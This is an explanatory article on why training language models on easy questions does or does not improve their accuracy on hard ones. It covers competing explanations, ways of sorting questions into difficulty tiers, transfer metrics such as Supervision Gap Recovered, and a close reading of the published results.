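# Shared skills or difficulty-specific shortcuts: explaining why training on one difficulty level does or does not carry over to another

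## The two explanations and what each predicts

Easy-to-hard generalization is a language model's improvement on hard questions after training on easier ones. A language model is a program that continues text. It gets most of its abilities in pretraining, a long first stage in which developers adjust its parameters (billions of internal numbers) until it predicts ordinary text well. Later, much smaller rounds of training fit it to particular tasks. To study these later rounds, researchers group questions into difficulty tiers using one stated measure, such as school grade, then train the model on one tier and test it on another. The change in accuracy on the tested tier is called transfer. Transfer is easy-to-hard when the model trains on the easier tier and hard-to-easy when it trains on the harder one.

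Published results disagree about how well training carries over between difficulty levels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that easy data often worked almost as well as hard data, and proposed that it draws out latent skills regardless of difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found limited transfer in both directions. The disagreement matters most when people can label only the easy questions, a situation researchers call scalable oversight. If easy training improves a skill that hard questions also use, easy labels can substitute for hard ones. If it improves only how the answers look, or teaches a trick that works on easy questions, then good scores on the questions people can check are poor evidence of performance on the rest.

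Suppose a pretrained model with no further training answers 40% of a set of hard questions correctly. After training on 1,000 easy questions, it answers 52% of the same set correctly. A separate copy of the pretrained model, trained on 1,000 hard questions instead, answers 54%. Training on easy questions raised accuracy by 12 points and training on hard ones raised it by 14, which looks like excellent transfer. What did training on the easy questions do to the model?

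### Three ways to fit a model

The answer depends partly on the kind of "training" used. The lightest method is to put a few solved questions in the prompt before the one to be answered. The model's parameters don't change; it continues the pattern of questions and answers in the text. Hase and colleagues used eight or ten such in-context examples. Models seem to learn less from these examples than one would think. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that models relied much more on the examples' set of possible labels, kind of text and layout than on whether the labels were correct.

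Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct answer to each training question more probable, which formally means minimizing −log p(answer | question) over the training set. Kordi and colleagues adjusted every parameter this way. A variant that needs fewer computing resources freezes the model and adjusts a small add-on.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and a program scores each one. In mathematics, the program usually compares the final answer with the correct one. The update then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Many versions also penalize the model for moving far from where it started.

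Training on the same easy questions can carry over to hard ones under one method but not another. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Alibaba's open Qwen models only on the simpler instances of its tasks. Performance on hard instances improved under every method except plain fine-tuning. A failure to transfer may therefore be due to the training method rather than the questions.

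### A skill, elicited or taught

According to the shared-skill explanation, questions at several difficulty levels require the same ability, and training on easy questions improved the model's use of it. If the questions in the invented case are word problems, that ability might be turning a sentence into an equation, which both two-step and eight-step problems require.

The explanation has two forms, elicitation and teaching. In elicitation, the model could already turn sentences into equations but did so unreliably, and training made it do so more often. In teaching, the model lacked the ability and acquired it from the training questions. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) separate the two by whether the ability was already within the model's accessible support, meaning the behaviours it can practically produce with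 a finite budget of sampling and search. They include "practically" because a language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so it could in principle produce almost any text.

Their formula for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty makes the point concrete. Write p₀ for the model's original probability of an answer, R for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The best achievable new distribution is then

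q(answer | question) ∝ p₀(answer | question) · exp(R/β).

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), which is about 20 when β is one third. A question the model used to get right one time in five it now gets right 83% of the time. One it got right once in a hundred attempts rises to 17%, which on a benchmark would look a lot like a new ability. And a question it got right once in a million attempts rises to about once in fifty thousand, which nobody will ever notice. Reweighting of this kind can produce large gains without adding anything. (The formula covers the questions in the training set. How far the shift extends to other questions is what transfer measures.)

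*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to explain how a few easy examples could be enough to elicit a skill. A learner doesn't know which of m rules governs the task. One example that fits only one of the rules removes all log₂ m bits of that uncertainty, or ten bits for 1,024 rules, even though the example's answer is only a short label. The paper illustrates this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows a model that can add which kind of answer is wanted, but a model that cannot add needs many more. *Bits That Count*, a study that measures how much information fine-tuning absorbs, reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance.

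The two forms predict different results on hard questions. An elicited skill should carry over up to the hardest tier at which the model already had it, while a taught skill should help only with hard questions that need little beyond what the easy ones taught.

### A format or a shortcut

The rival explanation is that easy training supplied something cheaper than a skill, and it too has two forms.

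Format learning means learning how an answer should look (an option letter, a certain length, a row of steps) rather than how to find it. This can raise measured accuracy because a program usually marks the answers and must locate each one first. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from a science benchmark. Before reinforcement learning, the model ended its reply by stating in plain words that the answer was B. Afterwards, it put the letter B in the box notation that mathematicians use for final results. Both answers were right, but a marking program that looks only in the box gave credit only to the second. Over 500 questions from the same benchmark, that program reported a gain of 30.6 points, while a program that reads the answer in either place reported a gain of 9.8 points on the same replies. The effect depends on the model, since almost none of the reported gain came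 from format in a larger pair of models trained by a different recipe. Lyu studied transfer from mathematics to other subjects, so these results don't measure the size of the effect between difficulty tiers.

Models also learn format quickly. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for well-formed mathematical answers, even when they were wrong. It kept pace with a model rewarded for correct answers for about 15 training steps, then levelled off. In *WildSci* (2026), the rate at which a marking program could find a valid answer settled near 95% within 20 steps, while accuracy kept rising. Something other than a findable answer must explain the later rise, but that is only one part of format, and length or the habit of writing out steps could still have been changing.

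A tier-specific shortcut is a rule of thumb that gives right answers on one tier and fails on others. One hypothetical example is adding the numbers whenever the word "more" appears, which will often work in short word problems but mostly fail in problems with eight steps. Another is choosing the option that repeats a word from the question. That option may tend to be right in easy multiple-choice science, but people who write harder exams know this and put the repeated word in a wrong option. A model that learns either rule from easy questions will do worse on hard ones than if it had never been trained on the easy ones. Kordi and colleagues observed accuracy below the untrained level on distant tiers, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test for shortcuts.

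### Why accuracy alone cannot decide

The 40%, 52% and 54% in the invented case could come from answer format alone. The untrained model might pick the right option on 54 of every 100 hard questions but word 14 of those replies in a way the marking program cannot read, so that it scores 40%. If easy training fixes the wording of 12 of those replies and hard training fixes all 14, the scores rise to 52% and 54%, even though the model picks the same options as before. Any format that all tiers share can produce transfer like this, in both directions, without any gain in skill.

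Elicitation produces the same three numbers, and so does teaching if it supplies what the model lacked on most of the hard questions. A tier-specific shortcut could not produce a 12-point gain on hard questions by itself, but it may well be reducing the gain. For example, format could add 15 points while a bad rule of thumb takes away 3. A real training run probably contains some of each of the four forms. Li and Liu warn that a gain does not by itself show whether training created a capability. Donoway and colleagues add that the starting score doesn't settle this either, since a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before training.

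Random rewards provide the clearest real example of the muddle. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning with unreliable marking, reports that they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they cannot have taught the model mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the seeming gains largely to the model adapting to the prompt template, which would be a format effect, and recalling test problems from pretraining. The survey's figures support the suspicion of recall. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for a Llama model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) leans toward elicitation, in which the prompt already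 calls up some useful behaviour and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small gain on a test set with less risk of recall, on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and suggests that format and elicitation together explain it. The survey leaves the question open, and accuracy figures alone probably can't settle it.

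Low transfer is no easier to interpret, because two tiers can share a skill without the test scores showing it. Fine-tuning on one tier may overwrite parameters that the other tier needs, so that forgetting cancels the improvement. The tested tier may also leave no room for improvement. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) points out that on an extremely easy benchmark, a model may need only the right format to score nearly perfectly, and further skill then can't raise the score. Labelling errors can also distort the comparison. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people with or working toward doctorates get as many as 40% of some specialized physics problems wrong. When they simulated hard training data with twice the labelling errors of the easy data, training on easy data gave better results on hard test questions once the easy data's error rate reached 10%. In the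 invented case, errors in the 1,000 hard training labels would lower the 54% and make the 52% look more impressive than it is.

### What each form predicts

Additional runs can separate explanations that fit the same accuracy figure. One of the most useful is the format-only arm, a comparison run whose training examples have the right format but trivial content, such as four-option questions about which of four numbers is largest. The table shows what each form predicts if it acts alone, assuming no forgetting, label errors or ceiling effects.

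| Form | Easy-to-hard transfer | Hard-to-easy transfer | Format-only arm | Widening gap between tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation of an existing skill | Gain close to that from hard training | Gain close to that from easy training | Well short of real questions, unless the format itself sets off the skill | Gain stays close to that from training on the tested tier |
| Teaching of a new skill | Gain only on hard questions that need little beyond the easy ones | Gain where hard questions use the easy steps | Little or no gain | Gain shrinks toward zero |
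| Format learning | Gain close to that from hard training, if the tiers use one format | Gain close to that from easy training, on the same condition | Matches real questions | No change until the format changes |
| Tier-specific shortcut | None, or a loss | None, or a loss | Misses the gain on the training tier and avoids the loss on others | Small gain on neighbouring tiers, loss on distant ones |

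Elicitation and format learning make nearly the same predictions except in the format-only arm. Both would produce a result like the invented one, in which easy training is worth 12 of the 14 points, so such a result would not distinguish them. If a format-only arm took the model from 40% to 51%, only one of those 12 points would be left for a skill to explain. If it took the model only to 42%, ten would be left.

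The "unless" in the table is a real difficulty, though, because writing out steps counts as format but is also how a model gets to the right answer on many problems. A format-only arm can therefore elicit a skill by accident. Reading the replies helps distinguish the two effects. If the untrained model was already giving the right answer in a form the marking program missed, the gain is only format. If its answers were wrong before training and are right afterward, the format has elicited a skill.

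The gains from newly taught skills and from tier-specific shortcuts both shrink as the difficulty gap widens. But learning a skill that hard questions don't need should leave accuracy on them at the untrained model's 40%, while a misleading shortcut should push it lower. Forgetting can also push accuracy below 40%, which is one reason to look at hard-to-easy transfer as well.

### Which failure counts for more

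Transfer from easy to hard questions and transfer from hard to easy ones are not equally strong evidence when the hard questions contain the easy steps, as they do in arithmetic word problems. Hase and colleagues counted problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. A model that works through an eleven-step problem has to perform many of the same kinds of steps that make up a two-step problem.

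In a simplified version of this, an easy question has one step, a hard question has that step plus an extra one, and the two steps succeed or fail independently. Accuracy on hard questions is then the product of the two steps' success rates. In the invented case, the untrained model might succeed at the easy step 70% of the time and at the extra step 57% of the time, which gives the 40% accuracy on hard questions. If easy training raises success at the easy step to 91%, hard accuracy rises to 52%, even though the model is no better at the extra step.

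Now suppose the extra step succeeds only 5% of the time. The same improvement, from 70% to 91%, raises hard accuracy from 3.5% to about 4.6%, which a test of a few hundred questions could not distinguish from no change. The shared skill has improved, and easy-to-hard transfer fails only because the model rarely completes the extra step.

Hard-to-easy failure is harder to explain if the skills are shared. A product of two success rates cannot exceed either of them, so a model that solves 54% of the hard questions by doing the steps must succeed at the easy step at least 54% of the time. If its accuracy on easy questions were below 54%, it would be getting hard answers right without doing the easy step, perhaps by using a shortcut or a memorized answer. Guessing would not explain the lower easy score as long as both tiers offer the same number of options, because guessing raises both scores.

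A milder result, with easy accuracy staying at 70% after hard training, is more likely. A shared skill could produce this if the whole improvement went into the extra step, raising its accuracy from 57% to 77%. But then 1,000 training questions, all of which used the easy step, would have left that step exactly as unreliable as before. That is possible, so the result wouldn't rule out a shared skill. It would still be much stronger evidence against one than a failure to carry over from easy to hard questions.

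The argument holds only when hard questions contain easier ones, and many don't. A college question about enzymes doesn't contain a third-grade question about the weather, and sorting questions into tiers by model error rate doesn't guarantee containment either. In such cases the two failures are about equally strong evidence. Hard-to-easy tests are also more exposed to two of the problems above, because a ceiling is most likely on the easy tier and labels are worst on hard training questions. In the invented case, the 70% leaves 30 points of room, so a ceiling isn't the problem, but somebody should recheck a sample of the 1,000 hard labels before reading much into a flat result.

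## Sorting questions into difficulty levels

Whether a result counts as easy-to-hard transfer depends on which questions the researcher calls easy. Some measures of difficulty, such as a question's school grade or an expert's rating, come from people, while others come from language models' answers. The two kinds often give different results, and the same question can fall in the easiest tier under one measure and the hardest under another.

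Hase and colleagues used six human measures of difficulty. Three were existing annotations of school grade, expert rating, and level in Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental skills from remembering a fact to evaluating a claim. The other three were the number of words in the question, characters in the answer, and reasoning steps needed to reach the answer. Each measure also needed cutoffs between tiers. On ARC, a set of American school science questions, they called grades 3 to 5 easy and grade 8 hard. For question and answer length, they called the shortest 30% easy and the longest 30% hard.

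The simplest model-based measure of difficulty is success rate, the share of attempts a model gets right. Loss is finer-grained because it depends on how much probability the model gave the correct answer, so it distinguishes a near miss from an answer that was far off. Hase and colleagues averaged loss over four small models, using them to stand in for people who cannot label the questions they want a larger model to answer. Item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability at the same time.

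Asking a model to rate the questions is cheaper than collecting answers, but the ratings are poor. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had language models sort questions from a college-admission reading and writing test into easy, medium and hard. The best large model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.578 for agreement with the real levels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the large models had trouble recognizing hard questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

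### The Rasch model

Kordi and colleagues used the simplest form of item response theory, the Rasch model. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty, and only the difference between them matters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model with ability 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, because 1/(1 + e^−1) is 0.73. Its chance is 50% at difficulty 2 and 12% at difficulty 4.

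Abilities and difficulties are estimated from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question. Fitting finds the values that make the table most probable. At the best fit, the predicted chances of a right answer to a question, added up over all the models, equal the number of models that got it right. Each chance falls as difficulty rises, so if every model answers every question, a question that fewer models got right must have a higher difficulty. The Rasch ordering is then practically the same as ordering questions by the share of models that got them wrong. The formula is mainly useful when test-takers have answered different questions, because it accounts for how able they were.

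Kordi and colleagues took their table from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with benchmark results for thousands of models. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each of the six benchmarks they used. They estimated difficulty separately for each benchmark, then sorted its questions into ten tiers of equal size, from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest). The ordering hardly depends on which models they included. When they refitted it with a random quarter of the models, its rank correlation with the full version was at least 0.998. Accuracy also fell from tier to tier for two newer Qwen3 models not used in the fitting.

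The tiers rank questions only relative to others in the same benchmark. The MATH questions all come from the hardest of that benchmark's five levels, so even tier 0 contains problems that people consider difficult. Tier sizes also differ between benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of expert knowledge, has about 1,200 questions per tier, while MuSR, a set of reasoning problems about long stories, has about 76. A score near 50% on 76 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

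More elaborate versions of the model add parameters for guessing, for an upper limit on success, or for discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Kordi and colleagues tried these versions and rejected them. With four parameters per question, problems that no model could solve were placed near the middle of the difficulty scale, because a low upper limit explained the failures as well as high difficulty did. The simple version avoids this, but it cannot represent a question that strong models fail more often than weak ones do, which can happen when a question is mislabelled.

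### How well the measures agree

Kordi and colleagues compared their scores with human measures using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The last column below converts each correlation into the share of question pairs that both measures would order the same way, which would be 50% by chance. The conversion is approximate because it assumes the scores follow a bell curve and have no ties.

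| Benchmark | Human measure | Correlation with Rasch difficulty | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer length | 0.56 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 | 67% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Question length | 0.42 | 64% |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 | 47% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 | 41% |

The first two rows show the highest correlations in the study, and most of the others were weaker than 0.3. No human measure worked across benchmarks. The correlation for steps in MATH may be low partly because all the problems come from one level, and a narrow range of difficulty pushes correlations toward zero. But answer length reached 0.56 on the same problems.

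A question's tier can be far from what its grade level suggests. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving landed in tier 9, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A college question about an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another landed in tier 0, perhaps because answering it mainly requires knowing the word "transferase".

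Hase and colleagues found that the human measures correlate only weakly with each other too, and that model accuracy fell as questions got harder on nearly every measure. The drop in accuracy is compatible with the table, because average accuracy can decline from grade to grade even when the questions within each grade vary enormously in difficulty for a model. Tiers based on human measures will then overlap heavily in how hard they are for a model. Kordi and colleagues suggest that this overlap is one reason earlier studies found more transfer than theirs did.

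Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) make a more direct comparison in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, a collection of six datasets with a difficulty score for every question. For competition mathematics, programming and chess, the scores come from human results, such as the share of contestants who solved a problem. For GSM8K, ARC and the common-sense test Winogrande, Ding and colleagues fitted item response models to leaderboard answers. To check these scores, they asked fifty participants which question in a pair was harder, with five people voting on each pair. The majority agreed with the model-based order on 94% of pairs for GSM8K, 74% for ARC and 73% for Winogrande.

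These rates are well above what the correlations would suggest, especially for GSM8K, where the correlation with step counts corresponds to a rate of about 67%. One explanation is that people comparing two word problems may notice awkward wording or an unusual setup that a step count does not capture. Selection may also have raised the rates. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's group searched for the subset of models whose difficulty rankings best matched human judgement. If the published rates come from that subset, some of the agreement is due to that search. The human judgements are uncertain too, since many participants reported that they could not easily rank the ARC and Winogrande pairs.

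### Which measure to use

The right measure of difficulty depends on the experiment's purpose. If the aim is to test whether people can supervise a model on questions they cannot label, the tiers should reflect how hard the questions are for people to label. Grade and expert rating are reasonable stand-ins, but the time or error rate of actual labellers would be better. Rasch difficulty is a poor choice here because the rolling-ball question would count as hard even though anybody could label it, and the enzyme question would count as easy even though most people could not.

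To find out what training changed inside the model, researchers should base difficulty levels on which questions the model gets wrong before training. Training on grade 3 questions and testing on grade 8 questions provides little evidence about extending a skill if the model could already answer most questions at both levels.

Leaderboard difficulty only approximates how hard a question is for the model under study, because it averages over models that may be unlike that one. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated difficulty for the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, from the answers of 1,000 models. Difficulties based on older models alone correlated at 0.83 with those based on newer ones, whereas measurement error alone would have lowered the correlation only to 0.97. Depending on the model family, between 30% and 45% of questions were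 also noticeably easier or harder than for Llama models of the same overall ability.

Sorting questions by the studied model's own success rate avoids this problem but introduces another. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and the researcher puts every question it fails on a single try in the hard tier. On a second try, the model will get about half of those questions right, so its accuracy will appear to rise from 0% to 50% even though it has had no training. Researchers can prevent this by sorting the questions with one set of attempts and measuring starting accuracy with a fresh set.

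Step counts track model difficulty only loosely, but they are useful for studying mechanism. Sorting by step count comes closer than sorting by error rate to guaranteeing that hard questions contain the easy steps, which makes a failure to transfer from hard to easy questions more informative. Researchers can build the tiers from step counts and then check that the model fails more often on the longer problems.

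### What else differs between tiers

Two tiers almost never differ only in difficulty. They may also differ in subject, for example, and that could be why transfer between them is weak. In Paquin and Jain's data, a question's subject alone, out of the 57 in MMLU, predicted 13.5% of the variation in difficulty, while its word count predicted 0.6%. Sorting MMLU by difficulty therefore also sorts it partly by subject. The same could easily happen in BBH, which combines many unrelated tasks.

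Length matters more in other benchmarks, as the correlations for MATH and BBH show. When hard questions have longer answers, training on 1,000 of them instead of 1,000 easy ones could change test scores either because the model sees more text or because it learns to write longer answers.

Answer format can make results especially misleading. StrategyQA is a set of trivia questions with yes-or-no answers. Hase and colleagues left out a split by answer length because it would put every "no" in one tier and every "yes" in the other, since "no" is a letter shorter. A model trained on the short-answer tier could learn to answer "no" to everything. It would then score 100% on that tier and 0% on the other, and the result would look like a complete failure of transfer, even though the two groups of questions were equally difficult. Milder versions of this problem are harder to spot, such as a tier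 in which option C happens to be correct more often.

Paquin and Jain found that questions were harder when the most tempting wrong option closely resembled the right one. A hard tier may therefore require carefully distinguishing similar phrases rather than more knowledge or longer reasoning.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

A question with a wrong answer key appears difficult for almost every model. Strong models choose the correct option, which is scored as wrong. Weak models guess, and on a four-option question their guesses match the wrong key about a quarter of the time, so they can outscore the strong models. This pattern is called negative discrimination in item response theory. *β³-IRT* (2019), which applied a version of the theory to simple classifiers, found that most items with negative discrimination had incorrect labels. When discrimination was held fixed, as in the Rasch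 model, the same items were estimated to be highly difficult.

The effect is large in MMLU. Paquin and Jain matched 5,984 of its questions to an earlier human review, which had found errors in 374 of them, about 6%. The flagged questions had an average difficulty of 1.86, against −0.10 for the rest, on a scale with a standard deviation of 2.24. If difficulty follows a bell curve with about that spread in both groups, flagged questions would make up very roughly a fifth of the hardest tenth, three times their overall share.

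Kordi and colleagues manually reviewed questions from the hardest tiers and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K they found five wrong labels, under 4% of the tier. But GSM8K's school arithmetic is easy to check, and a reviewer without specialist knowledge could miss errors in expert-level questions.

Wrong labels in a hard training tier make training on hard questions look less effective than it would be with correct labels, and wrong labels in a hard test tier hide part of any gain. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong and training raises true accuracy by 10 points, the measured gain is about 8 points if the score on the mislabelled questions stays the same, and less if the model stops giving the wrong answers that match those labels.

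Answer patterns can help find questions that are mislabelled or have no objective answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the responses of 114 models on seven benchmarks to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had one of these faults, compared with 3% of the others. About one in five flagged questions had neither fault, and some of those may be the hard questions an experiment needs, so a person should check flagged questions before anyone deletes them.

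### Removing a confound

Stratifying means sorting questions into tiers separately within each subject, then combining the results, so that every tier has the same mix of subjects. Suppose a benchmark has 100 history questions and 100 physics questions, and physics is harder for the model. Sorting all 200 together puts 80 history and 20 physics questions in the easy half, and the reverse in the hard half. Suppose also that training on the easy half raises accuracy by 10 points on history questions and 2 points on physics questions, regardless of their difficulty. The average gain is then 8.4 points on new questions with the same mix as the easy half, and 3.6 points on the hard half. Transfer seems to drop by more than half as difficulty rises, even though the gain depends only on the subject.

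If the researcher sorts the history and physics questions by difficulty separately, each half has 50 questions from each subject. Training that raises history and physics scores by different amounts will then raise the average score of both halves equally. Any remaining difference between the halves must come from something other than the balance of subjects.

Stratifying is awkward for a property like length, which takes many values, so matching is usually easier. For each hard question, the researcher finds an easy one of similar length with the same number of options, and discards questions without a match. Similarly, researchers can drop suspect questions and repeat the analysis. Paquin and Jain found that features of a question's wording predicted difficulty differently in science and mathematics than in other subjects. The difference remained after they removed questions with flagged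 labels, so label errors had not caused it.

Matching discards questions, and it can also reduce the difference in difficulty between tiers, because some supposed confounds are part of what makes a question hard. For example, an eight-step problem usually needs a longer answer than a two-step one. Matching the two tiers on answer length would keep the two-step problems with the longest answers and the eight-step problems with the shortest, removing much of the difference in difficulty along with the difference in length. In such a case, it is better to leave the answers as they are and equalize the total amount of training text by using fewer eight-step problems or more two-step ones.

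## Measuring how much training carries over

To measure transfer fully, a researcher trains a separate copy of the model on each difficulty tier and tests every copy on every tier. The results go into a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each training tier and a column for each test tier. Each cell holds the change in accuracy from the untrained model. In the invented case, easy training raised accuracy on easy questions from 70% to 91%. If hard training raises it to 85%, the matrix in percentage points is:

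| Trained on | Change on easy questions | Change on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | +21 | +12 |
| Hard questions | +15 | +14 |

The +21 and the +14 lie on the diagonal, where the training and test tiers match. With the tiers ordered from easiest to hardest, cells to the right of the diagonal show easy-to-hard transfer and cells to the left show hard-to-easy transfer. The diagonal takes the most care to measure because its test questions must come from the training tier but not from the training set. Otherwise, the model can score well by remembering answers.

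Comparing cells down a column is safer than comparing them along a row, where the test questions change as well as the score before training. Cells in a column share both, so only the training differs. In the easy row, the gain drops from 21 points to 12 on hard questions, mostly because hard questions are harder to improve with any training. Even hard training, which ought to suit them best, raised the score on them by only 14 points. The drop therefore doesn't show that only a little over half of the improvement carried over.

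### Supervision Gap Recovered

Hase and colleagues reduce the hard column to one number, the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (E − U) / (H − U)

E, H and U are the model's accuracies on hard test questions after easy training, hard training and no training, respectively. The share of the gain from hard training that easy training also achieves is (E − U)/(H − U). In the invented example, this is (52 − 40)/(54 − 40) = 12/14, or 86%. A value of 100% means easy training worked as well as hard training, and 0% means it worked no better than no training.

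SGR can also be written as 1 − (H − E)/(H − U), which makes its main weakness easier to see. If hard training barely helps, H − U is so small that small errors in measured accuracy can change SGR a lot. Suppose hard training had raised accuracy only from 40% to 42%, and easy training had raised it to 41.7%. SGR would be 85%, almost the same as before. On a test of 600 questions, six more right answers for the hard-trained model would lower SGR to 57%, and six fewer would raise it to 170%. In the original case, the same changes would lower SGR only to 80% or raise it to 92%.

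A poor baseline inflates SGR. If a better prompt raised the untrained model's score from 40% to 50% and both trained models' scores stayed the same, SGR would drop from 86% to 50%, even though easy training still fell only two points short of hard training. SGR can also mislead when both kinds of training do harm, because the minus signs cancel. With the original 40% baseline, scores of 35% after easy training and 34% after hard training would give an SGR of 83%, which looks like excellent transfer even though both models got worse. Anyone who reports SGR should also report the gains.

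### Easy examples for a base model

Hase and colleagues made the first strong claim that easy training elicits knowledge a model already has. Their main model was Llama 2 70B, a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to answer questions. They also tested smaller Llama 2 models, a chat version, and two models from other developers, Qwen-72B and Mixtral. The questions came from four datasets: ARC (school science), MMLU (high-school and college science and mathematics), StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia), and GSM8K (math word problems).

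Each run used very little training. In some, Hase and colleagues gave the model prompts with eight or ten solved examples. In others, they used 160 training questions, either to fit a small classifier to the model's internal activations or to adjust an add-on to the frozen model. The add-on generally received 12 updates over three passes through the questions. They repeated each experiment with five random selections of training data.

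With examples in the prompt, SGR was between roughly 70% and 100% on every dataset. On ARC, using easy, medium or hard examples changed accuracy on hard questions by at most 0.2 points. The add-on method's SGR was in the same range on every dataset except GSM8K. On MMLU, SGR was near 100% for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues say they do not claim to have taught the models new skills. They contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Swayamdipta and colleagues, in which BERT, a far smaller language model, did worse on common-sense tests after training on easy examples than after training on hard ones. The results could differ because BERT learned less in pretraining. If so, one might expect SGR to rise with model size within the Llama 2 family too. It didn't, but it was already too close to 100% to rise much.

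The 70-to-100% range covers only the best estimates. In an appendix, Hase and colleagues give 95% intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling both the test questions and the training runs. The table shows these intervals converted to lower and upper bounds.

| Dataset and difficulty measure | SGR on hard questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| ARC, expert rating | 0.98 | 0.62 to 1.34 |
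| ARC, Bloom's taxonomy | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| MMLU, high school or college | 0.97 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 0.79 | 0.19 to 1.39 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 0.72 | −0.21 to 1.65 |

Only two of the six intervals lie entirely above 0.7, and both come from ARC. For college questions in MMLU, easy training probably gave at least a third of the benefit of hard training and may have given all of it. For StrategyQA, the result is compatible with easy training giving no benefit. All six estimates are high, which is some evidence that the true values aren't low, but the three ARC rows reuse the same questions and so aren't independent.

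The appendix also lists the same p-value, 0.0788, for MMLU and StrategyQA, as a test of whether SGR differs from zero. That fits the StrategyQA interval, which includes zero, but not the MMLU interval, which excludes it. The MMLU interval and p-value could both be right, because ratios often have lopsided distributions that a plus-or-minus figure describes badly, or one may be a misprint. By the listed p-values, two of the six results miss the usual 5% threshold, although the main text calls the results statistically significant.

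The intervals are much narrower when the test covers all questions instead of only hard ones, at 1.00 ± 0.27 for MMLU and 0.87 ± 0.32 for StrategyQA. But those tests include easy questions, which favor models trained on easy questions.

Hase and colleagues also widened the difficulty gap by giving the model examples from ARC and testing it on college questions. SGR was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones. High-school examples had given 97%, but they came from MMLU, like the test questions, so the drop from 97% to 74% may reflect the change of dataset as well as the change in difficulty. The drop from 74% to 57% isolates difficulty better, since both sets of examples come from ARC.

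The 17-point difference in SGR is also small in terms of answers. Ten examples raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on the whole MMLU selection from 48.3% to 56.8%. If they raised accuracy on the college questions by about as much, 17 points of SGR amount to about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, or nine of the 603 college questions. A difference of nine questions would be weak evidence on its own, but Hase and colleagues also saw accuracy decline in several models of similar size as the gap between training and test difficulty widened. This makes the direction of the effect more believable than its size.

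Training on hard examples led to higher accuracy on easy questions than training on easy examples did on some datasets, and lower accuracy on others. On GSM8K, training on easy examples worked better for easy and medium problems, while training on hard examples worked better for hard ones, so the two were about equally good over the whole dataset.

Some of the apparently elicited skill could be recall. Hase and colleagues could not check whether the test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data, and they suspected that Qwen-72B had trained on StrategyQA. If training on either easy or hard questions prompts a model to recall answers it has seen, SGR will be close to 100% even if no reasoning skill carries over.

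### Training on one tenth of the difficulty range

Kordi and colleagues filled in almost the whole matrix of training and test difficulties. Their paper appeared in November 2025 and then in the March 2026 proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They used seven instruction-tuned models (already trained to follow requests and answer questions) from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. In each run, they trained all of a model's parameters for five passes through one of a benchmark's ten difficulty tiers, then tested the model on the other nine. With seven models, ten tiers and six benchmarks, this took 420 training runs.

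Models improved mostly on tiers close in difficulty to the one they were trained on. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 14B did well on neighbouring easy tiers after training on the easiest one, but its results quickly got worse from tier 5 upward. When the training and test tiers were far enough apart, accuracy fell below the untrained model's, whether the test tier was harder or easier. The clearest failure to transfer from hard to easy was on BBH, the collection of mixed reasoning tasks, where training on the hardest tiers lowered accuracy on easy questions. On ARC, training on any tier barely changed accuracy on the others. On GSM8K, transfer was moderate in the Qwen models and absent between most tiers in the Llama models.

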